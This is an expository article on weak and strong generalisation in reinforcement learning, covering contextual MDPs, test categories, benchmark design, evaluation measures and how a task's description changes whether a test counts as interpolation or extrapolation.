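# Weak and strong generalisation in reinforcement learning: new combinations of known factors and values beyond the training range

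## What do weak and strong generalisation mean?

Weak and strong generalisation are terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Both mean performing well on tasks that differ from those in training. Weak generalisation is good performance when each setting appeared in training, but never in that combination. Strong generalisation is good performance when at least one setting lies outside the range that training covered. For example, if a simulated robot has practised carrying light loads over ice and heavy loads over gravel, it needs weak generalisation to carry a heavy load over ice and strong generalisation to carry a load twice as heavy as any in training.

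### Agents, policies and families of tasks

At each step, the learning program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, such as the angles and speeds of a walking robot's joints. It takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Later rewards often count for less, in which case the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The best policy has the highest expected return.

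The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a distribution ρ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues observed in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that much research had tested agents on exactly the MDP they trained on, and that the resulting policies often failed on slightly altered versions of it. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, still describes learned policies as often failing beyond their training distribution. The usual way to describe many versions of a task at once is a contextual MDP,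 a family of MDPs that share their states and actions but differ in their transitions, rewards or starting states according to a variable c, the context. Each value of c gives one ordinary MDP. In most formulations, c changes only between episodes.

The context is often a list of numbers, c = (c₁, …, cₙ), where each entry is a task parameter, or factor, such as the strength of gravity, the length of a robot's limbs, the weight of its payload or the direction in which it should walk. How well an agent can perform depends a good deal on whether it can see these factors. Biedenkapp gives a toy case in which action and context are each 0 or 1 and the reward is 1 only when the two differ. An agent that sees the context can earn the reward every time, but if both contexts are equally common, an agent that doesn't see it and keeps no memory earns the reward half the time, whatever its policy.

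An agent with memory could do better by trying an action and working out the context from the reward. Konidaris and Doshi-Velez (2014) model this situation in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*. The parameters are drawn at the start of each task, then stay constant and hidden from the agent. Their example is a baseball player who has learned with several bats and can pick up and use a similar one of unknown weight and length. They expect knowledge to carry over to the extent that the hidden parameters are few, the environment's behaviour varies smoothly with them, and the agent can either ignore them or identify them from experience. Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020), in *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, extended the model so that hidden parameters govern rewards as well as transitions. Their agent infers a latent task variable, a vector that represents which task it is in. This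 vector need not equal the true parameters or even have the same number of entries.

Two neighbouring fields study the same families of tasks. Transfer learning uses what an agent learned on earlier tasks to improve its performance on later ones. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent across many tasks so that it can quickly adapt to a new one, using experience gathered in that task to adjust its behaviour. A zero-shot test gives the agent no data from the new task and no training on it beforehand, although Kirk and colleagues allow a policy with memory to adjust itself within the single test episode. The words "weak" and "strong" describe only how far the new task lies from the training tasks, not how much help the agent gets in the new task.

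### Four kinds of test

C is the set of tasks that the training procedure could have produced, and Vᵢ is the set of values that the i-th parameter takes across the tasks in C. A test task then falls into one of four categories.

- Same-distribution test: the experimenter draws fresh tasks by the procedure that produced the training tasks. Every test task lies in C, even if the agent never happened to meet it.
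- New combination: the task lies outside C, although each of its parameters has a value in the corresponding Vᵢ.
- Held-out value inside the range: at least one parameter has a value that is not in Vᵢ, but every parameter lies between the smallest and the largest value in its own Vᵢ.
- Beyond the range: at least one parameter is smaller or larger than every value in its Vᵢ.

Weak generalisation is good performance on new combinations of known factor values, and strong generalisation is good performance on values beyond the training range. Held-out values inside the range fit neither definition, so they need their own name. Same-distribution tests are the mildest. In the Procgen suite of video games, for example, the agent trains on 200 generated levels of a game and then plays levels from the generator's full output.

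A value has to count as "seen in training" if training could have produced it. If an experimenter samples friction evenly between 0.5 and 1, the agent will almost certainly never meet a friction of exactly 0.7312, but that value would not be counted as held out. Some factors, such as a colour scheme or a game mode, have no order and therefore no range, so Kirk and colleagues count any unseen value of such a factor as outside the training set.

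"Out-of-distribution" describes any test task that the training distribution could not have produced, whether it has a new combination of values, a held-out value or a value beyond the training range. Recent definitions are about this broad. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses the term when the training and test distributions have different supports, meaning different sets of tasks with non-zero probability. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), a paper on racing unfamiliar cars, defines its out-of-distribution contexts as a subset held out from training. A reader cannot tell from the phrase alone how far the test tasks were from the training tasks.

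There is also no agreed threshold for "good performance". The basic measure is the expected return on the test tasks. Many papers also report the generalisation gap, which is the average return on the training tasks minus that on the test tasks. Kirk and colleagues advise against relying on the gap alone, because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero even though it is useless.

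### Friction and gravity

The same survey gives an example in which an agent trains in a simulator with two parameters, friction and gravity. Some training tasks vary friction from 0.5 to 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and the others vary gravity over the same range with friction fixed at 1. The agent therefore encounters low friction and low gravity, but never both at once. The four test tasks below are written as (friction, gravity).

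| Test task | Friction value | Gravity value | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | seen | seen, together with this friction | same-distribution |
| (0.5, 0.5) | seen, but only at gravity 1 | seen, but only at friction 1 | new combination |
| (0.2, 0.5) | below the range | seen, but only at friction 1 | beyond the range in one factor |
| (1.1, 1.5) | above the range | above the range | beyond the range in both factors |

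The training ranges have no gaps, so the example contains no held-out value inside them. If friction had varied only from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.9 to 1 during training, the friction of 0.8 in the task (0.8, 1) would be such a value.

The definition of a new combination above looks at each factor separately because the survey's own definition conflicts with its examples. Kirk and colleagues call tests on new combinations "combinatorial interpolation" and define the term by the convex hull of the training tasks, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. Plotted on a square, the training tasks form two edges that meet at the corner (1, 1), so their convex hull is the triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5). Friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5 everywhere in that triangle, but to only 1 for the task (0.5, 0.5) and 1.4 for (0.5, 0.9), which the survey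 also gives as an example of combinatorial interpolation. Both tasks therefore lie outside the hull, and the hull definition, taken literally, would make them extrapolation. Using the range of each factor separately gives the full square from 0.5 to 1 on both sides, which contains both tasks and matches what Kirk and colleagues evidently mean.

Kirk and colleagues also rank these tests by difficulty. They expect interpolation along an ordered factor to be easiest, followed by new combinations that involve an unordered factor, then values beyond the range of an ordered factor, and finally unseen values of an unordered factor. They also expect a test to be harder when more factors are new in either way. The ranking is based on reasoning, not measurement, but it roughly matches what the words "weak" and "strong" imply.

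### Related terms, and a parallel in the study of language

"Interpolation" and "extrapolation" are the most common alternatives to "weak" and "strong", but they correspond only loosely. Values beyond the training range always count as extrapolation, but usage differs for new combinations. The survey classes them as a kind of interpolation. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) equates interpolation with in-distribution evaluation and extrapolation with out-of-distribution evaluation, which seems to make a new combination extrapolation. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a separate term, "out-of-combination" generalisation, for unseen combinations of known elements, but its introduction also describes people as extrapolating to such combinations. The separate term is more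 useful because it makes clear what is being tested.

Research on language has a better-developed vocabulary for this contrast. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts and rules, and productivity is the ability to handle sequences longer than those in training. Kirk and colleagues apply both terms to reinforcement learning, using block stacking as an example. An agent shows systematicity if it can stack familiar blocks in new configurations, and productivity if it can handle more blocks than it trained with. For tasks with controllable parameters, they propose testing systematicity with new combinations of known values and productivity with values beyond the training range.

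Research on language used the terms "weak" and "strong" decades before they became current in reinforcement learning. In *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, Hadley (1992) argued that sentences can be new to very different degrees, in reply to claims that neural networks had learned the structure of language because they could process new sentences. A network shows weak systematicity if it can process new sentences after training in which every word appeared in every position that it takes in the test. It shows strong systematicity if it can process a word in a position where that word never appeared during training. For example, a model that has seen "Mary" only as the subject of a sentence, and can still handle "Mary" as the object, is strongly systematic (Phillips, 1994, *Connectionism and Systematicity*).

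Hadley applied the distinction to a network that St. John and McClelland had described in 1990. Its sentences used ten nouns and ten verbs in active and passive forms, which makes 2,000 possible sentences. The network trained on 1,750 of them and gave the correct meaning for 97% of the remaining 250. Each noun fills each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences, so training could have lacked some noun in some position only if all 200 of those sentences had landed among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely with a random split. The network had almost surely been trained on every word in every position, so the test could show no more than weak systematicity.

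If subject, verb and object are treated as three factors, Hadley's weak systematicity is exactly a test on new combinations. Strong systematicity matches strong generalisation only partly. "Mary" as object is more than a new combination, because the object factor never took that value in training. But the word itself is familiar, and because words have no numerical order, it does not lie beyond a training range. The example does not test productivity either, because the sentence is no longer than the ones in training.

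### One pair of labels, several tests

Perez and colleagues use the terms in the sense defined here. Their example is an agent that has some broken actuators, moves over ground that changes with the weather, and pursues one of several goals. Weak generalisation is success with unseen combinations of damage, ground and goal, and strong generalisation is success with a new kind of damage, ground or goal. They cite 2018 work by Hu and others on combinations of rewards and dynamics, and they tested the idea on a simulated four-legged robot. Later in the paper, however, they widen weak generalisation to mean good performance on any unseen task with closely related dynamics or rewards. This explicitly includes the usual tests of meta-reinforcement learning, which draw new tasks from the training distribution. They also describe weak generalisation as in-distribution and strong as out-of-distribution,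 although strictly the training distribution could not have produced a new combination. A "weak generalisation" score under the wider definition may therefore come from a same-distribution test, which is less demanding than a test on new combinations.

Three years earlier, Jang (2017) defined the terms differently in *Expressivity, Trainability, and Generalization in Machine Learning*. Generalisation is weak when training and test data come from the same distribution, or from distributions that differ by small perturbations such as sensor noise, a change of lighting or gradual wear. It is strong when the test distribution is very different but the same underlying process generates both sets of data. Jang also calls the pair "interpolation vs. extrapolation". Jang's favourite example of strong generalisation is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go only by playing against itself but,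 according to Jang, can outwit a human player, a kind of opponent absent from its training. This example fits none of the four kinds of test, because no list of parameters describes how a human opponent differs from the program's own earlier play. Generalisation to the task (0.5, 0.5) is weak for Perez and colleagues, because the agent has met both values, but could well be strong for Jang, because the task had zero probability in training.

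Other fields use the terms for tests that have little to do with either scheme. In research on recommender systems, Marlin (2003), in *Modeling User Rating Profiles For Collaborative Filtering*, hid one rating from each known user and called predicting it weak generalisation. Strong generalisation meant predicting ratings for users who were absent from training. *When Newer is Not Better* (2023) still uses the terms this way and recommends the strong version as the better guide to practical performance. A new user may have ordinary tastes, so "strong" in this sense implies nothing about values beyond the training range. For Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, strong generalisation means correct results on inputs of any size, such as when sorting lists far longer than those in training. That is a beyond-the-range test with length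 as the factor, and it is close to what linguists call productivity.

The terms also have another use within reinforcement learning. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach*, trained a network to predict the return of policies it had not seen. In their weak setting, the training policies covered the full range of performance, from poor to good. In their strong setting, the network trained only on poor policies and was tested on better ones. The policy under evaluation varies here rather than the task, but the strong setting resembles a test beyond the training range, with performance as the factor. On a simulated double pendulum, with a fifth of the policies used for training, the prediction error across the methods they compared was between 0.004 and 0.007 in the weak setting and between 0.13 and 0.18 in the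 strong setting, roughly twenty times larger or more.

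## How is each kind tested?

To test generalisation, the researcher chooses which factors vary and which values each one takes in training, then holds back some combinations or values for the test. Kirk and colleagues call the full setup an evaluation protocol, which consists of the training tasks, the test tasks, any limits on how training may sample its tasks, and the amount of experience allowed. One simulator can be used with many protocols, so knowing which simulator a paper used is not enough to tell which kind of generalisation it measured.

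### Building a test on a grid

Suppose a simulated walking robot carries loads over slippery ground. Friction takes four values and the load takes seven, from 1 to 7 kg, which makes 28 possible tasks. If the researcher chooses the training values of each factor independently, training includes every combination of the chosen values, which leaves no new combinations of them to test. To test weak generalisation, the training tasks must pair some frictions with only some of the loads.

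In the grid below, training uses all four frictions but only the loads of 2, 3, 5 and 6 kg. The researcher removes four of these 16 combinations so that each friction and each load loses one. Each value still occurs in three of the 12 remaining training tasks.

| Friction | 1 kg | 2 kg | 3 kg | 4 kg | 5 kg | 6 kg | 7 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | beyond | train | train | inside | train | combination | beyond |
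| 0.4 | beyond | train | train | inside | combination | train | beyond |
| 0.6 | beyond | train | combination | inside | train | train | beyond |
| 0.8 | beyond | combination | train | inside | train | train | beyond |

Fresh episodes in the "train" cells test performance on the training distribution. The "combination" cells test weak generalisation, the 4 kg column tests a held-out value inside the training range, and the 1 kg and 7 kg columns test strong generalisation.

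Cells with the same label can still differ in difficulty. The task with friction 0.4 and 5 kg has training tasks above it, below it and to its right, so an agent may pass by doing roughly what it does in those. A harder test would remove the whole block of 5 and 6 kg at frictions 0.2 and 0.4 from training. This would still leave 12 training tasks that include every value, but it would leave the task with friction 0.2 and 6 kg with no trained neighbour. Position also matters beyond the training range. At friction 0.8, the 7 kg task is next to a trained 6 kg task, so a failure there suggests that the load is the cause. At friction 0.2, the agent has not practised 6 kg either, so a failure could come from the load or from its combination with slippery ground.

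Four training tasks along a diagonal would still include each value once, but friction and load would always rise together, so the agent could not tell their effects apart. The survey's friction and gravity example is less extreme because one factor varies while the other stays at 1. Kirk and colleagues still expect every form of generalisation to be harder in that case than after training in which both factors vary at the same time, at least a little.

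Researchers can also easily hold out less than they intended. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) presents a benchmark in which a simulated three-fingered robot moves blocks into goal shapes. Some agents trained on pushing a block that always started in the same place, yet coped well when it started elsewhere. According to Ahmed and colleagues, this is probably because the agents had already pushed the block to many positions while exploring. A researcher can hold out a load because it stays constant during an episode, but fixing a block's starting position doesn't hold out the other positions the agent can push it to.

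### Why random seeds cannot separate the two kinds

Procgen, the suite of video games with 200 training levels, builds each level from a seed, a number that fixes every random choice the level generator makes. The researcher can choose how many seeds the agent trains on, but not what the levels contain. The agent can train on one level, a small set, or all but a few held-out levels. Each option gives a same-distribution test, because the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels.

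Some test levels may well combine features in ways that the 200 training levels did not, but the average score also includes levels that contain nothing new. Seeds have no meaningful order, so level 5,000 is no further from the training levels than level 201. The generator also cannot produce a value beyond its own range. To separate weak from strong generalisation, researchers would have to label the generated levels by their features or modify the generator to expose its settings. Kirk and colleagues point out that reading the settings is often easier than making them adjustable.

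In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 21 of the 55 environments use seeds. Controllable environments instead take the parameters themselves as input, which makes a grid like the one above possible. Kirk and colleagues favour a mixture of the two, such as MiniHack. The researcher specifies parts of a dungeon level in a description language, which allows a controlled test, and random generation fills in the rest, which adds variety.

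### What four benchmarks let a researcher hold out

CausalWorld is built mainly to test values beyond the training range. Each parameter has two ranges, A for training and B for out-of-distribution tests. Floor friction, for example, runs from 0.3 to 0.6 in A and 0.6 to 0.8 in B, while gravity runs from 7 to 10 in A and 4 to 7 in B. After training on A, a researcher can draw one parameter from B to isolate its effect, or draw all of them from B. If training samples all of A, this split contains no new combinations of known values, although users can define other sets. For friction and gravity, this split also tests only one direction, towards rougher floors and weaker gravity.

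CARL, a library that Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) present in *Contextualize Me*, is more flexible. It makes the physical settings of well-known simulated tasks adjustable. It has 145 such settings, 91% of them continuous, so a researcher can construct all four kinds of test. Nearly all of the settings (99%) change how the environment behaves and only 4% change the reward, so CARL is better suited to testing new physics than new goals. Benjamins and colleagues used it to run the survey's protocols on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They varied the length of the pole and the time between the agent's decisions. The first training set filled a rectangle of values for these two factors. The second let each factor range freely while the other varied only slightly, and the third let each factor vary while the other stayed at a single value. The last two leave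 new combinations to test, and on these an agent that saw the settings and one that did not were both unreliable.

CompoSuite, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks from 2022, almost exclusively tests new combinations. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) lists CompoSuite's factors as four robot arms, four objects, four obstacles and four objectives, which combine to make 256 tasks. None of these factors has an order, so no value can lie between or beyond those in training.

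The difficulty of a CompoSuite test depends heavily on which tasks are held out. Each pair of elements, such as a particular arm with a particular obstacle, occurs in 16 of the 256 tasks. If a researcher holds out 16 tasks at random, each pair still occurs in 15 training tasks on average, so the agent is tested only on new combinations of familiar pairs. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) instead held out the 16 tasks that pair the Panda arm with a wall in front of the object. The 240 training tasks included this arm and this obstacle many times, but never together. An even harder test keeps only one training task for some element, such as the IIWA arm, and tests the agent on the other 63 tasks with that element.

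Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for one robot arm, such as closing a door or pushing an object, is harder to classify. Its simplest meta-reinforcement learning test, ML1, uses a single task. According to the Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, the agent trains with 50 random object and goal positions and is then scored on others, which is close to a same-distribution test. ML10 and ML45 train on 10 and 45 types of task and hold out five more. A new type is an unseen value of an unordered factor. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes success on a new type as composing learned skills in new ways, which would bring it closer to a new combination. But Meta-World, unlike CompoSuite, does not divide its tasks into a fixed list of parts, so it is hard to check that training included every part. Ahmed and colleagues (2020) similarly complained that it is unclear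 how much opening a door differs from opening a drawer.

*Meta-World+* revises the Meta-World benchmark. It lets researchers assemble their own sets of tasks, and it adds sets with 25 training tasks as a middle option that takes less compute than the largest sets. It also keeps both the old and new reward functions and has users select one explicitly. At some point after the original release, the new functions had overwritten the old ones, and later papers compared results across the two. When McLean and colleagues trained one published method, PaCo, on the same ten tasks, its success rate was 26% with the old rewards and 74% with the new ones.

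### The predicted order of difficulty

Kirk and colleagues' ranking of tests by difficulty predicts better performance on the grid at 4 kg than at 1 or 7 kg. The ranking does not exactly cover the four "combination" cells, because it includes only new combinations that involve an unordered factor, but the natural reading places their difficulty between that of 4 kg and that of 1 or 7 kg. Across the benchmarks, it predicts that CompoSuite's new combinations are easier than most of CausalWorld's range B, and that ML10's new task types are the hardest of all. Scores from different benchmarks cannot test the ranking because the tasks themselves differ in difficulty, so a fair test needs several kinds of held-out task in one simulator.

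The survey also predicts that training on more tasks should help even if they cover the same range, and that a wider training range should make values beyond it easier to handle. More experience with the same tasks should help only up to a point. The survey considers standard methods unlikely to succeed at all on the harder tests that involve extrapolation, because nothing in training determines the right behaviour at unseen values. Success there would require additions such as prior knowledge, suitable assumptions built into the agent, or adaptation.

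All of this is conjecture, and it could be wrong about either kind. A load of 6.1 kg is beyond the training range but may be easy, because it probably needs almost the same gait as 6 kg. A heavy load on ice is a new combination of known factors, but it could be hard if it needs a gait that the agent wouldn't learn from heavy loads on gravel or light loads on ice.

### Measures

The return is the obvious measure because training maximises it, but its scale can change from task to task. Success rates are easier to compare if "success" means the same thing in every task. CausalWorld uses a graded version, the fraction of the goal shape's volume that the blocks fill. This makes very different tasks comparable, but it can overstate what an agent has learned. None of the methods that Ahmed and colleagues tried learned to stack two blocks, yet a robot can score nearly 0.5 on that task just by pushing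 the lower block into place.

The generalisation gap is harder to interpret, because it is also small for an agent that never learned much. When Ahmed and colleagues varied all of CausalWorld's parameters at once during training, their agents rarely made significant progress, even after 100 million steps. The performance of such an agent can hardly drop outside the training range. The gap can also be small because the test tasks are easier, and its size means little if the rewards are on different scales. Kirk and colleagues would still use the gap to choose between agents with similar test scores, or where a user cares most that performance will not drop after deployment.

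A more informative comparison uses a specialist, an agent trained directly on the test task. Benjamins and colleagues define the optimality gap as the average, over the test tasks c, of

G(c, π*) − G(c, π)

where G is the return, π is the policy under test and π* is the best possible policy for that task. The best policy is usually unknown, so a specialist stands in for it. This is expensive, because every test setting needs its own training run, and the specialist may itself fall short of the best possible return.

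A large optimality gap can result from training on many tasks at once rather than from a failure to generalise. Benjamins and colleagues trained one general CartPole agent on 64 pole lengths and a specialist on each length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average than the specialists and completed around 40% fewer episodes, even though it had trained on every length.

Comparing the general agent with specialists on both sets of tasks helps separate a failure to generalise from the difficulty of the new tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds in 80% of episodes on the training loads and 50% at 7 kg, while specialists reach 90% and 60%. The generalisation gap is 30 percentage points, but the agent trails the specialists by 10 points on both sets, so the whole drop comes from the difficulty of carrying 7 kg. If the specialists had also reached 90% at 7 kg, the agent's shortfall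 would have grown from 10 points to 40, and the extra 30 could fairly count as a failure to generalise.

### What distorts the scores

Tests beyond the range are especially prone to this problem, because extreme settings often change how hard a task is for any agent. Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent to swing up and balance a pendulum under default settings, then changed one setting at a time to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its default. Performance was steady for some settings and dropped sharply for others, including gravity and the pendulum's length. But they note that the best achievable return may also fall, and that some extreme versions may be impossible to solve. Values outside the training range may also make a task easier. In CartPole, for example, a shorter time between decisions gives the agent more chances to correct the pole.

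A different distortion arises when no single policy could do well on all the tasks. Irpan and Song (2019) propose in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a benchmark should allow at least one policy that is optimal on every training and test task. Image classification meets the equivalent condition almost automatically, because changing the brightness of a photograph of a dog does not change its correct label. In reinforcement learning, however, changing the task can change the right action. In their example, which resembles Biedenkapp's toy case, gravity varies between tasks, but a simulated robot without memory observes only the positions and speeds of its joints.

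Benjamins and colleagues state the condition more exactly. Any two tasks either share an optimal policy or have a state that the agent can reach in both and where the optimal actions conflict. To show this, they build a shared policy state by state. If the agent can reach a state in only one task, the policy takes the best action for that task. If the agent can reach it in both and some action is best in both, the policy takes that action. The construction fails only at a state that the agent can reach in both tasks but where no action is best in both.

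CompoSuite has such conflicts by design. Its wall and doorway stand in the same place but block opposite parts of the space, and the agent cannot tell them apart by their observed position. If an agent doesn't know which obstacle it faces and fails on a new combination, it may therefore lack information rather than the ability to recombine what it learned. Letting the agent see the parameters or giving it a memory can resolve the conflict, but neither guarantees success. Irpan and Song stress that even when one policy is optimal everywhere, others may do equally well in training and worse in the test. On the grid, for example, a policy could be perfect in all 12 training cells and behave arbitrarily at 7 kg. Once the conflicts are resolved, a generalisation test should measure how policies that do equally well in training differ outside it.

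Tuning can make the test score misleading even when the training and test tasks are properly separated. Reinforcement learning results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate. If a researcher chooses these settings, or when to stop training, by looking at results on the held-out tasks, the score no longer measures how the agent would handle tasks that nobody had looked at, even though the agent never trained on them. Researchers usually prevent this by using a third set of tasks, the validation set, only for such choices. On the grid, two of the four "combination" cells could be used for tuning and the other two for the final score. Tuning only on same-distribution tasks avoids using the held-out kind of task at all, but it may lead to settings that generalise poorly.

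Letting an agent practise in the new task before scoring it changes what the test measures. In their meta-reinforcement learning tests, McLean and colleagues gave each agent ten episodes to adapt. The agents needed some adaptation for a fair test, because Meta-World hides the goal position from them in these tests and a zero-shot score would partly measure luck. But the result shows how well the agent performs after learning from the new task, not whether its earlier training was already enough. Irpan and Song note that meta-learning of this kind also trains the policy to perform well after adaptation, which is a different objective from performing well immediately. Scores from before and after adaptation would separate what the agent could already do from what it learned in the new task, especially alongside the scores of an untrained agent given the same ten episodes.

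## Is the line between the two sharp?

The line is sharp once a researcher has fixed the list of factors and the training tasks. But the researcher chooses the list, and most families of tasks can be correctly described by several different lists. The same test task can be a new combination under one list and lie beyond the training range under another.

Many changes of description don't affect whether a test case counts as a new combination or as beyond the training range. If training covers loads from 2 to 6 kg, a load of 7 kg is still beyond the range in pounds or on a logarithmic scale, because both conversions keep the loads in the same order. The classification can change when the new description merges several factors into one number, as with force and mass, or reorders a factor's values, as with compass directions.

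### Force and mass

Suppose an agent moves a block along a frictionless track. Each task sets the block's mass and the motor's maximum force, and the agent chooses the direction and size of the force at each step, up to that maximum. By Newton's second law, the block's maximum acceleration is the maximum force divided by the mass.

| Force (N) | Mass (kg) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Label by force and mass | Label by acceleration |
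|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | training task | training task |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | training task | training task |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | training task | training task |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | new combination | beyond the range |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | beyond the range in both factors | same as in training |

Acceleration is the physically relevant quantity here. If the agent observes only the block's position and speed, and the reward depends only on these, then the task (20, 20) is identical to (5, 5) and (10, 10), and any policy will score the same on all three. The "weak" test, (5, 10), requires new behaviour because the block needs twice the longest stopping distance in training, so an agent that brakes at the usual point will overshoot.

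Small changes to the set-up can reverse this conclusion. With air resistance, a heavy block loses less speed than a light one, so mass matters separately from the ratio and (20, 20) becomes a new situation. And if the agent receives force and mass as inputs, its neural network may respond wrongly to the number 20, which it has never processed, even though the agent has already learned the right behaviour.

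Engineers use a general form of this idea, Buckingham's π theorem. It lets them rewrite a relation between physical quantities in terms of fewer numbers, all of them ratios whose units cancel. *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem* (Girard, 2023) showed that a control policy transfers exactly between systems that match in these ratios, once its inputs and outputs are rescaled. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard, 2025) tested this on a simulated pendulum with mass 1 kg, length 2 m and maximum torque 8 N m. With gravity at 10 m/s², the ratio of torque to mass × gravity × length is 0.4. A pendulum of 2 kg and 4 m with a maximum torque of 32 N m has the same ratio, although its mass, length and torque all exceed the original values. If the episode length and reward weights are scaled accordingly,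 the rescaled policy earns the same reward on the second pendulum as the original policy earns on the first.

Where the ratios differed, the rescaled policy had no such guarantee, though it generally still did better than the unscaled one. The direction of the change also mattered. Extra torque did no harm, because the policy did not use it. A test can therefore be easy even if it lies beyond the training range under every description that Pascoa and colleagues considered.

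### Eight compass directions

Suppose a robot learns to walk in seven of the eight main compass directions and is then tested on the eighth, south-east. Measured anticlockwise from east, the training directions run from 0° to 270° in steps of 45°, and the test direction is 315°. Perez and colleagues use a held-out direction like this to test strong generalisation.

Whether 315° lies beyond the training range depends on how the researcher numbers the angles, because directions form a circle. Counted from 0° to 360°, 315° is larger than every training value. Counted from −180° to 180°, the same direction is −45°, a held-out value between the trained values −90° and 0°. Ord (2024) makes a similar point about spheres in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*. A polygon on a sphere divides the surface into two finite parts, and neither is obviously the inside, so the difference between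 interpolation and extrapolation seems to be one of degree. Under either numbering, 315° lies in a 90° gap between the robot's trained directions, while the other gaps are 45°.

A third description gives each direction an east and a north component, which are the cosine and sine of the angle. South-east is then (0.71, −0.71). The robot has already encountered an east component of 0.71 when walking north-east and a north component of −0.71 when walking south-west, so under this description the test is a new combination of known values.

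Describing the direction by its cosine and sine is at least as natural as describing it by its angle. Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025), for example, represent angles this way in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*. It also suits the reward that Perez and colleagues use, which is proportional to the robot's speed in the goal direction. That speed equals cos θ times the eastward speed plus sin θ times the northward speed, so the reward depends on θ only through cos θ and sin θ.

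If the researcher holds out north (90°) instead, both labels change. As an angle, north is inside the range, between the trained angles 45° and 135°. As a pair of components, (0, 1), it is beyond the range, because none of the other seven directions has a north component above 0.71. If the researcher turns the axes by 45°, north becomes the new combination and south-east becomes the value beyond the range.

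### Convex hull or separate ranges?

The label also depends on the researcher's definition. In the friction and gravity example, the convex hull that Kirk and colleagues rely on is a triangle where friction plus gravity is at least 1.5. Their own new combination, (0.5, 0.5), falls outside it.

The hull also depends on the scale used for each factor. The task (0.7, 0.75) lies just outside the triangle because its values sum to 1.45, below the required 1.5. On logarithmic scales, the condition becomes friction × gravity ≥ 0.5. This task's product is 0.525, so it is inside. Both values are within their separate training ranges of 0.5 to 1 on either scale.

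Separate ranges are therefore the better definition for these tests. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) defines the same construction formally in work on image generation. The "Cartesian-product extension" of a training set contains every combination of the values that its factors, or groups of factors, take in training. In one experiment, the training images show two balls at heights between 0 and 1, but never both in the upper half. The extension adds all the missing images. The convex hull would add only those where the heights sum to at most 1.5, so two balls at 0.6 would count as interpolation and two at 0.9 as extrapolation, although both pairs combine heights seen in training. Lachapelle and colleagues call the whole missing region extrapolation, while Kirk and colleagues would call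 it a form of interpolation.

Unlike separate ranges, the hull contains the same points when the axes are rotated, which is an advantage, as the compass example shows. Staying within the separate ranges also doesn't guarantee that a new combination will be easy. The rate at which friction slows a sliding block depends on friction × gravity. That product is between 0.5 and 1 in the survey's training tasks but only 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5), so the survey's standard example of a new combination also takes the product beyond its training range.

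It is impossible to tell from data alone which description is right. Lachapelle and colleagues explain that if one set of hidden factors accounts for the observations, any reversible relabelling of those factors does so equally well, provided the function that turns factors into observations changes to match. An agent that infers a latent task variable may therefore arrange tasks differently from the true hidden parameters, which Perez and colleagues use to define weak and strong generalisation. A task beyond the researcher's range could then lie between familiar tasks in the agent's representation.

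### Is everything extrapolation in high dimensions?

A more radical objection is that almost every test in high dimensions is extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new sample as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training samples, and argue that this almost never happens above about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the convex hull of N earlier points if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and inside it if N is above that threshold. For d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

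Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They used a network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection to turn each image into 512 numbers, then kept a random 10, 20 or 30 of them. With a million training images, 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the hull when they kept 10 numbers, 26% when they kept 20 and 1% when they kept 30. Since such networks often perform very well, the researchers conclude that being outside the hull is normal and a poor guide to performance.

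One reply is that images occupy only part of the space of possible pixel values. They lie near a manifold, a curved surface that far fewer variables can describe. Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this reply. In one of their simulations, a single variable generated all the data along a bent path, and the number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the path. Curvature has a similar effect in the compass example, where a single angle specifies any direction, yet each of the eight points on the circle lies outside the convex hull of the other seven.

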